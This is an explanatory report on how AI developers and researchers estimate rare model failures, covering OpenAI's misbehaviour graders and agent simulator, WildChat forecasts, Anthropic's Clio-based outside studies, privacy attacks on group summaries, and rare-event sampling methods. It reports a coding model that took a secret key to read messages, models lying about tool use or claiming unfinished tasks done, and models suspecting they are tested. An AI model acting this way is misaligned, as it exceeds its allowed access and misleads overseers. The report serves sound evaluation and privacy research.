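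People can identify false alarms by reading the 120 flagged replies, but these come from private conversations, often about the most sensitive subjects. Failures that the grader missed are much harder to find. If it had caught only half of 40 failures, the other 20 would be among nearly a million unflagged replies.

The evidence on missed failures is thin for the same reason. To test its grader for coding agents, OpenAI had only 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severe misbehaviour. The grader rated each transcript ten times, and 97.6% of the ratings were severe. But even if it had caught all 21 every time, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such cases it catches would extend down to 84%. To imitate a kind of misbehaviour nobody had foreseen, the researchers removed the description of a category from the grader's instructions. The grader then rated fewer than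 half of the severe cases as severe.

### Coding agents

An agent that writes software may take hundreds of actions in one task, such as editing files or contacting online services. Replaying the task with an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate those systems. The simulator has access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past actions and their results, and read-only access to online services.

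Williams and colleagues tested the simulator with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge saw the real and simulated versions of a task and had to pick the real one. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So as agents do more, a realistic test requires more private data, including the company's code and past actions.

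In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The grader flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If both models were equally prone to it, a gap at least this large in Astra's favour would occur in about one in 10,000 comparisons. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

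Neither model received the highest rating, which is for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit for this rating is one in 18,000 tasks. But the grader had only given it in false alarms or artificial tests, so nobody knows how reliably it would detect a real case.

Astra's reasoning also showed suspicion of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This check would miss any suspicion that did not appear in the written reasoning.

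### What removing identifiers protects

OpenAI's software strips account details and identifiable information from the conversations before the researchers use them, and the study reports only aggregate figures, which reveal almost nothing about any individual. By the formula from the genome attack, publishing 20 averages computed from 700,000 people shifts an attacker's membership test by √(20/700,000), or about 0.005 standard deviations.

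A formal guarantee would still make the rarest failures hard to measure. Suppose each person contributes one conversation and OpenAI splits a privacy budget of 1 evenly among the 20 rates. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28 conversations. In a sample of 700,000, that is 4 per 100,000, about the same as GPT-5.4's real rates for extremism (4.6) and self-harm (3.7). In a sample of 200,000, it is 14 per 100,000. This noise would hide the rates for extremism and self-harm but not the rate for lying about tools.

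The text of the conversations is a much greater risk, because people can reveal who they are without giving a name, as some of the scientists interviewed by Claude did. ChatGPT users may confide more than those scientists. De-identification lowers the risk from OpenAI's own staff and from leaks, but it would not make the conversations safe to publish, and users are protected mainly because OpenAI does not release them.

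The users had allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, but that permission does not cover publishing them either.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators therefore cannot repeat the study. They also lack the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to judge, for example, whether a model knew a statement was false. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well outsiders could predict misalignments using WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. Its creators collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users explicitly agreed to let the creators collect and publish their de-identified conversations.

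The researchers drew about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 3. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, whereas Williams and colleagues had found 0.91 with private conversations and a somewhat different set of models. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

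Williams and colleagues tested three models with both sources, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to the real rate, although the conversations were well over a year older than the model.

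WildChat gave much worse estimates for six kinds of misbehaviour that matter most when models act as agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few very large errors probably account for much of this gap, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The weakness is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sampling more of these conversations would not supply the missing long tasks.

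Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know whether the model was actually uncertain.

Consent makes it possible to publish the evidence. Anyone can read a WildChat conversation, see why the grader flagged the reply, and disagree. Evaluators can also test models from competing companies on the same conversations, which they can't do with private ones because the companies don't share them. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies this way. Anthropic had also tested 11 of those models with an automated auditing tool, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that their grader, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. A second grader produced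 nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat's conversations come from volunteers who knew that strangers might read them, so they may have avoided the subjects on which a failure would do most harm, including self-harm and delusions. They also consented before AI agents made it cheap to trace people from what they write. For ordinary chat, WildChat can still show roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but it is too imprecise to show that a dangerous failure is rare enough. It is a poor guide to failures in agents.

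Outsiders also could not have measured WildChat's errors themselves, because that required the real failure rates, which only OpenAI had. The errors may be different for another company's models or for next year's users. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to validate newer public sets against their private data in the same way. Anthropic has instead tried letting outsiders study summaries of groups of private conversations.

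## Anthropic: letting outsiders study conversations through group summaries

Outsiders can read every conversation in WildChat but none of the private ones OpenAI used. In 2026, Anthropic gave three outside research teams a level of access between these two. The teams wrote their own questions about people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic's software answered the questions for each conversation, and the teams received only counts and short summaries of groups of similar conversations.

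Anthropic calls this software Anthropic Insights, though its original name was Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works.

### From conversations to group summaries

The software handles an open-ended question, such as what the user wants Claude to do, in five stages:

1. **Describe.** Claude reads each conversation and answers the question in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
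2. **Group.** Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the answers into a preset number of groups.
3. **Drop small groups.** The software removes any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** Claude reads 50 answers from each remaining group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short title and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
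5. **Screen.** Claude rates how private each summary is, from 1 (it could single out a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody). The software removes those with a rating of 1 or 2.

For multiple-choice questions, the software simply counts the answers.

The third stage resembles k-anonymity, but because the summaries are free text, a sentence about a large group can still contain a detail about one member. Tamkin and colleagues say this makes formal guarantees hard to apply, so they rely on tests. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a Claude model found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the final summaries.

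The last result is weaker than it looks, because there are far fewer summaries than conversations. If the groups averaged 100 conversations, the figure used in the paper's cost estimate, the test covered only about 50 summaries. By the rule of three, up to 6% of summaries could still contain private information.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and 84% in a similar set about harmful topics.

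### What the three teams asked and found

Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. All came from consumer accounts, because Anthropic excluded business customers.

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab asked what work people bring to Claude, who directs it and where the collaboration goes wrong. More than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person directed the work and Claude assisted. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the lab used 17 questions and found friction, such as a misunderstood request, in 49.7% of conversations.

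The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. The influence could run in either direction.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had Claude estimate how long each coding task would have taken without AI and compared this with the actual time. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with developers' real completion times in an earlier study.

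Sampling error hardly matters for patterns this common. With 250,000 conversations, a share near 50% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Errors in Claude's assessments of the conversations are a greater risk, and the teams had little ability to detect them.

### What the teams could not check

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes several ways the answers can mislead. If a question asks what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation, even those where it behaved well, so the question needs an option such as "nothing notable". Stanford's question about friction evidently had one, since half of the conversations showed no friction.

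The summaries can also exaggerate harm, because the instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly and it tends to do so even when the problem is minor. For example, it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic had checked whether descriptions of a conversation's topic were accurate, but not whether judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings were. It strongly advises against using the group summaries to measure how common a harm is.

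Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams could not, because every new data set needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading groups with the real data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected its wording had caused such errors.

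Anthropic also withheld or edited groups that covered 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. Its contracts let the teams publish unfavourable findings, and it shared most evidence of misuse. But it did not share descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, so a team auditing those safeguards would have missed some of the most relevant evidence.

### What a minimum group size hides

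The appendix does not give the minimum group size. If it was 50 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 5,000 would have only about an even chance of reaching the minimum in a sample of 250,000, because it would produce 50 cases on average. A 90% chance would require an average of about 60 cases, or a rate of 1 in 4,200.

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations produces two or three cases, far too few to form their own group. Anthropic would have to analyse 6 million conversations to expect 60 cases. At the prices in the 2024 paper, a basic run of that size would cost about $2,900, so cost need not be an obstacle.

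The absence of a group is therefore weak evidence that a failure is rare, because it shows only that there were at most 49 cases. The 95% upper limit on the expected number of cases is 62, or 1 in 4,000 conversations. At that rate, 49 or fewer cases would occur 5% of the time. If auditors knew the count was zero, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 83,000.

Even the weaker limit assumes that all the cases land in the same group. K-means assigns every conversation to a group, so rare cases usually join a larger one. Suppose Claude falsely says in three conversations that it has tested some code, and all three join a group of 500 ordinary coding conversations. A random sample of 50 descriptions has a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. Even if it did, the summary would still describe the other 500. If the descriptions answered a question about the user's request, they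 would not mention the false statement.

Common behaviour can disappear too. Anthropic notes that when Claude describes the same behaviour in different ways, the cases can be split across several groups, so 60 cases might form two groups of 30. The software merges some groups that are too small, which keeps their conversations in the data but puts different activities under one summary.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. An auditor would also need this number to calculate what the system misses.

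Anthropic's safety staff use a version of the tool that the outside teams could not access. It has no minimum group size and no final privacy screen, and a few authorised employees can trace a group back to individual accounts. The safety staff used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines.

### Looking for a known pattern

Rare behaviour is easier to study when researchers know what they are looking for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to rate 1.5 million conversations on questions set in advance. They wanted to know how often Claude might lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with their own values.

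A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Tech Digest gives the rate as 1 in 1,300, and the rate for a rarer pattern as 1 in 6,000. At that rarer rate, 1.5 million conversations would contain 250 cases, and a sample as large as each team's in the pilot would contain about 42, just under a minimum of 50.

A fixed question counts all the cases together, even if Claude would have described them differently. In the pilot, Anthropic still suppressed categories with too few users, but a reader can sometimes recover the missing number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations have low frustration and 29% have medium, so the one remaining conversation must have high frustration. CMS rules forbid publishing figures that allow this. Anthropic accepts the risk unless the recovered number reveals something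 about an identifiable person or organisation. Accepting it incidentally helps an auditor who is counting rare failures.

Researchers can also use a fixed question as a filter and group only the conversations that pass. Anthropic did this before the 2024 US elections to find political misuse. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a filter applied to 6 million would find about 60 cases. But if the filter wrongly passed one conversation in 10,000, it would also let through about 600 conversations without the failure.

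Grouping can help separate the two, because false alarms are often alike. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about job applications and about the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. An outside auditor could recognise such groups from their summaries, provided each group was large enough to be kept.

### What the privacy auditors tried

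Before publishing the teams' results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack them. The auditors had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and the offer of more. They acted as a "motivated intruder", a standard from the UK's data protection regulator that describes a competent person who uses any public source to identify someone.

An attack would succeed if it linked a person to their use of Claude or revealed a sensitive fact about them. Exposing a small recognisable group or an organisation's secret plans would also count. How precisely an attack had to identify people depended on the subject. For example, narrowing a group down to 20 real people would be much worse if they wanted to end a relationship than if they liked swimming.

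The auditors did not identify anyone. They linked one summary to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project.

The result is fairly good evidence that the published text does not easily identify people. The attacks on the scientists' interviews cost less than 50 cents each, so $1,000 would pay for at least 2,000 such attempts, about one for each of the 2,077 rows Anthropic released.

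To prevent even links to software, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which would hide more rare behaviour. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, a pattern would have to occur in about 1 in 500 conversations to form a group in a sample of 250,000.

### Planted conversations

The Imperial auditors worked only from published material. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studies an attacker who also adds conversations to the data, hoping to make a summary include information from someone else's conversation.

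The researchers built a local copy of Anthropic's system rather than attacking the live one, and mixed artificial medical conversations with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the diagnosis. A summary disclosed the diagnosis in up to 65% of cases, and the diagnoses the attacker extracted were almost always right. A language model that guessed from the same three facts was right 22% of the time.

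The 65% comes from the most vulnerable of four model families, in a data set of about 1,000 conversations. With Claude models, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% with 100,000 conversations, although the attacker in that test knew five symptoms. Across the four families, the final privacy screen passed all 163 summaries from which the researchers had extracted a diagnosis, and it gave more than half of them the best possible rating.

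When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to the system. In the pilot's appendix, it calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It reasons that the attacker would not know the questions or the dates of the sample, and that the planted conversations would have to be picked in the random sample and pass human review.

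Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not test this. An outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design in advance. Privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. Anthropic itself has found automated accounts sending Claude large numbers of coordinated messages.

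Random sampling still strongly protects any particular person. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation has a 0.1% chance of being included, and planting more conversations cannot change that. The protection would be much weaker in a study of a narrow subject, such as a rare disease, if Anthropic had to include most of the relevant conversations to reach a useful sample size.

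### Adding a formal guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, designed a similar system at Google that satisfies differential privacy, in the version that allows a small excess probability, δ. One of Urania's designers, Peter Kairouz, is also a co-author of the attack on Clio. The system does not depend on a language model to recognise private information:

1. It adds noise when it calculates the centre of each group.
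2. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that then fall below a minimum.
3. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
4. A language model writes the group's summary from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never sees a conversation, so it has nothing private to repeat.

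Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. In the table, the total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for the groups, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Protection | Total privacy budget (ε) | Topic coverage | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
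| None | – | 0.907 | – |
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 | about 3,700 |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 | about 3,300 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 | – |
| High | 5 | 0.078 | about 300 |

The researchers mainly blame the noisy grouping. With a smaller budget, the algorithm produces fewer usable centres, and many are so far from the real conversations that none are assigned to them. Small topics probably disappear first. A group's centre is an average, and the noise needed to hide one conversation shifts an average of 20 conversations 100 times as far as an average of 2,000. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics were missing. But between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by 11% while coverage fell by 36%, which suggests to them that the method may exclude certain kinds of conversation.

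A language model preferred Urania's remaining summaries to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, although it gave both systems low scores.

Even the setting that the researchers call high privacy, with a total ε of 5, is weak by the usual standards. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, not everything a person has written. For someone with ten conversations in the data, the effective ε could be 50.

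Even a weak privacy guarantee can make a practical attack unreliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania at ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the diagnoses they extracted were right, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary, so an attacker couldn't trust the diagnoses it contained. At ε = 50, a weaker guarantee, 58% to 100% were right.

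Anthropic Insights is more useful than Urania for an auditor looking for unforeseen failures, because it preserves many smaller topics that Urania loses. But with a sample the size of the pilot's, neither is likely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

### Counting without grouping

Urania uses much of its privacy budget to find groups that nobody has specified. An auditor who already knows which failure to look for doesn't need those groups. Anthropic could have Claude answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation, count the accounts with at least one "yes" and publish the count with Laplace noise. Each account would change the count by at most one, so the privacy guarantee would cover everything a person wrote from that account.

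The table compares this with the alternatives for 250,000 conversations from different users, assuming that Claude's answers are correct and that nobody can recover a suppressed count by subtraction.

| What the auditor sees | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| An exact count of zero | 1 in 83,000 |
| A noisy count of zero or less, at ε = 1 | 1 in 69,000 |
| No group or category, with a minimum of 50 | 1 in 4,000 |

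The noisy count gives users a formal privacy guarantee, yet its limit is 17 times lower than the limit from a minimum group size. The minimum leads to a much higher limit because it hides every number below 50, whereas the noise usually changes the count by only one or two.

False alarms would matter more than the noise, as they can with OpenAI's graders. A wrong "yes" once in every 10,000 conversations would add about 25 false alarms to a count of two or three real failures. Someone with permission to read the flagged conversations could remove the false alarms before Anthropic added the noise, but outside auditors would have to trust that person's judgement.

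## Estimating failures too rare to count

A hospital needs data from another patient to add a test case for its diagnostic model. A language model's output, however, is partly random, so a developer can run one user's question through it thousands of times and get different answers without collecting anyone else's data. The developer can then study much rarer failures, but only on the questions it already has.

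### How far 200 people's prompts can go

Suppose an evaluator has one prompt from each of n people and lets the model answer each prompt K times. Prompt i has its own failure probability p_i, and the evaluator wants to know the average for all users. The variance of the estimate is

Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK).

The first term comes from variation between prompts. Some prompts are riskier than others, and the n people's prompts may by chance include too many or too few of the risky ones. The second term comes from variation within prompts, because the model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Running each prompt more times shrinks only the second term.

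For example, suppose the model fails in 10% of its answers to one in ten users and never fails for the rest, so its overall failure rate is 1%. With prompts from 200 people, the standard error is as follows.

| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.70 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.30 points |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.22 points |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.21 points |

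Even with unlimited repeats, the error would not fall below 0.21 points, the same as with 2,200 people and one answer each. Repeats are therefore useful here, but they can't remove the error that comes from having only 200 people's prompts. If the model always failed on some prompts and never on the others, repeats would add nothing.

The same limit applies when none of the 200,000 answers is a failure. That result shows that the model rarely fails on these 200 prompts, but by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of users could still write prompts on which it always fails.

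Rewording a harmful question can change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% in the riskiest version.

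They also found that asking the same question many times reveals failures that a single answer misses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 questions. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

### Why counting failures is not enough

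The simplest way to estimate a failure rate p is to generate N answers and count the failures. For a rare failure, the relative standard error is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes about 100 million answers at a rate of one in a million, and 100 billion at one in a billion. OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations had the same problem at failure rates well above one in a million. Two older techniques from statistics and physics need far fewer answers.

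### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling uses an altered version of the model that fails more often. If an answer y has probability p(y) under the original model and q(y) under the altered one, each failure counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. The estimate from N answers is

(1/N) Σ (over all failures y) p(y)/q(y).

These weights are easy to calculate for language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

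Suppose the original model fails once in a million answers, and the altered model makes every failing answer 100,000 times as likely. The altered model then fails in 10% of its answers, so a batch of 1,000 contains about 100 failures. Counting each failure as 0.00001 and dividing the total by 1,000 estimates the original model's failure rate with a relative error of about 10%.

The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model makes some failures much more common than others. Suppose half of the original model's failures are insults and half are threats, but the altered model writes insults in 10% of its answers and threats in only one in a million. Almost every batch of 1,000 answers contains about 100 insults and no threats, so the estimate is half the true rate. About one batch in 1,000 contains a threat, whose weight of 0.5 makes the estimate about 500 times too high.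 The estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is wrong, and a batch without threats gives no sign that its estimate is too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. The squared relative error is

[(1 − r) + χ²]/(Nr),

where r is the share of the altered model's answers that fail. The term χ² measures how unevenly the altered model has raised the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if it has raised them all by the same factor. In the example with threats, χ² is about 25,000, and the standard error is about 16 times the true rate.

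### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. If L₁ to L_m are increasingly strict conditions and L_m is the failure itself, then

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_m | L_{m−1}).

For toxic answers, the conditions could be rising scores from a toxicity classifier. The evaluator generates 1,000 answers, finds the score that the top tenth exceed, and uses those top answers to produce 1,000 new ones above that score. The evaluator repeats this with the new answers until they are toxic enough to count as failures.

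In an ideal case, a failure that occurs once in a million answers can be divided into six levels, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the squared relative error at each level is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The six errors add up to 0.054, so the total relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. This takes 6,000 answers, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same precision. In practice, the new samples at each level resemble the ones they came from, so they carry less information than independent samples and the error is larger.

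*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a short string of tokens provokes an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The study tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its program turns random numbers into prompts, so it can change the numbers slightly and keep the prompts that produce longer answers. The study used levels of 1 in 10, with 1,000 samples each.

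For Claude, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate was about 1 in 3,000, based on 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have found about one case on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was 1.3%.

The method does not need anyone's data or access to a model's internals. But it uses generated prompts unlike those real users write, and changing how they were generated changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five runs agreed with the direct count. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about the accuracy of estimates far below the range of those comparisons.

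### Harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often five openly available models comply with harmful requests. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of ChatGPT or Claude do not have.

For each of the 313 questions, the researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 answers by the altered model with a count from 10,000 answers by the original. Most estimates agreed with the counts. The researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling and can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

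The direct counts cannot confirm much lower rates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 answers contain one failure on average. Even ten failures in 10,000 answers give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The comparison also left out every question with a count of zero. Nothing directly confirms an estimate such as 1 in 8 million, although further plain sampling showed that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers sooner.

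Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting to unfinished answers. Their program pauses the model at several points, copies some of the answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights of the remaining answers so that the estimate is correct on average, even if it misjudges which answers are heading for a failure.

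They first tested it on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. They had a budget of 14,336 samples to estimate how often a story about a girl and a mysterious cabinet turns toxic. The reference rate of 1.24 per 100,000 came from about a million ordinary stories, 13 of which were toxic. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000.

Averaged over 40 runs, three versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference, but this close agreement was partly luck. For the version with the least scatter, a single run had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, more than the rate itself, so even the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. That version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and it gave a zero estimate in 3% of runs, compared with an expected 84% for plain sampling.

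Another version chose which stories to copy by their toxicity scores alone and did worse than plain sampling, probably because a story's ending is hard to predict from its first few words. The better versions used the model's activations early in the story and switched to the score later. The method of Angell and colleagues also did worse than plain sampling on this task. Its standard deviation was 3.7 per 100,000, while that of plain sampling with the same budget would have been about 2.9.

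A second test used Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, and compared the estimates with a reference count from 10,000 answers. For three kinds of harmful request, with failure rates from 0.25% to 3.8%, the average estimate over five runs was off by 14% to 26%. Plain sampling would have been about as precise for the two more common failures, but the new method's estimates had less than half the scatter for the rarest.

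### Working back from a model that fails often

Safety training can make a failure too rare to count, but it also leaves a record of what it changed. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use this record to estimate how often the trained model still fails. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. One task was to compare two secret codes without the running time revealing anything about them, and the model failed if it used an ordinary equality test.

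ALE reverses the effect of the training on each token's probability:

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the model before training. Higher values give models that fail more often. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers to the task failed.

The logarithm of the failure rate is often nearly linear in α, so the researchers extend the line back to α = −1. They get the slope from the same batch by averaging, over the failing answers, how fast each answer's log-probability changes with α.

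Small errors in the slope matter because the line is extended so far. Suppose the failure rate falls by a factor of 5 with each step. Starting from 12% at α = 4.5, the rate would be about 1 in 58,000 at the trained model, 5.5 steps away. If the factor were 5.5, the rate would be about 1 in 97,000.

The researchers tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct counting, the lowest a few per 100,000. Each count included at least five failures, and counting the rarest failures required hundreds of thousands of answers. With 1,024 labelled answers per batch, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the count. Finding a suitable α took many more answers, but those answers did not need labels.

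The same batch also allows an importance-sampling estimate. The table shows both estimates for five of the 12 rates that came from harder tasks, in which the model wrote whole functions. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count exactly. The last column shows how many of the directly counted failures used code that also appeared among the batch's failures.

| Direct count, per 10,000 | ALE's line | Importance sampling | Failures also in the batch |
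|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 72 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 100% |

Importance sampling failed when the altered model rarely wrote the kinds of failure the trained model produces, as in the example with threats. In the first row, its estimate was 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, so an evaluator without the direct count could not have seen the problem. ALE's line was usually more accurate in these cases, but it was eight times too low for the rarest failure and five times too high for another.

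### Events as rare as one in a billion

To test lower rates, researchers need events whose true probability they can find without waiting for them to happen. Yang and colleagues mostly used the appearance of a particular token in the 10 to 50 tokens a model writes after "Once upon a time". At every step, the model assigns that token a probability, even if it is only one in a billion. They added up these probabilities over many ordinary continuations, counting each token only until its first appearance. For the rarest events they tested, this gave reference values with an error of about 1%.

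The method, iterative unalignment, trains an altered model for importance sampling. Training raises the target token's probability, while a penalty keeps the model close to the original so that it doesn't concentrate on a few ways of producing the token. The study covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The events included combinations of tokens, as well as text that a classifier rated as profane.

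Training for a single token used 38,400 continuations, after which 128 more were enough for a rough estimate. For 60 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

The trained model needed about 1,100 continuations to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten for 50-token texts, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. These figures are for probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. With training included, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

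The method saved less computation on harder events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient as plain sampling once training was included. For a sequence that occurred about once in 390 texts, training made the method use 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2.

Training can also use a token's own probability as a guide. A developer looking for cases where an agent deletes important data might have no such guide and no independent way to check the result. The most precise evidence at one in a billion is therefore about harmless words, while direct checks on harmful answers stop at around one in 10,000.

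*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies failures that are rare because few prompts cause them. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the most likely token. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular token, for 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. An earlier study had measured these rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, which leaves a relative error of 48% in its measured rate.

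Importance-sampling methods that search for suitable inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations never gave zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The researchers' own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its estimates varied more and some were far too low.

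The best method depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. One established score for a true rate q and an estimate e is

q/e − ln(q/e) − 1.

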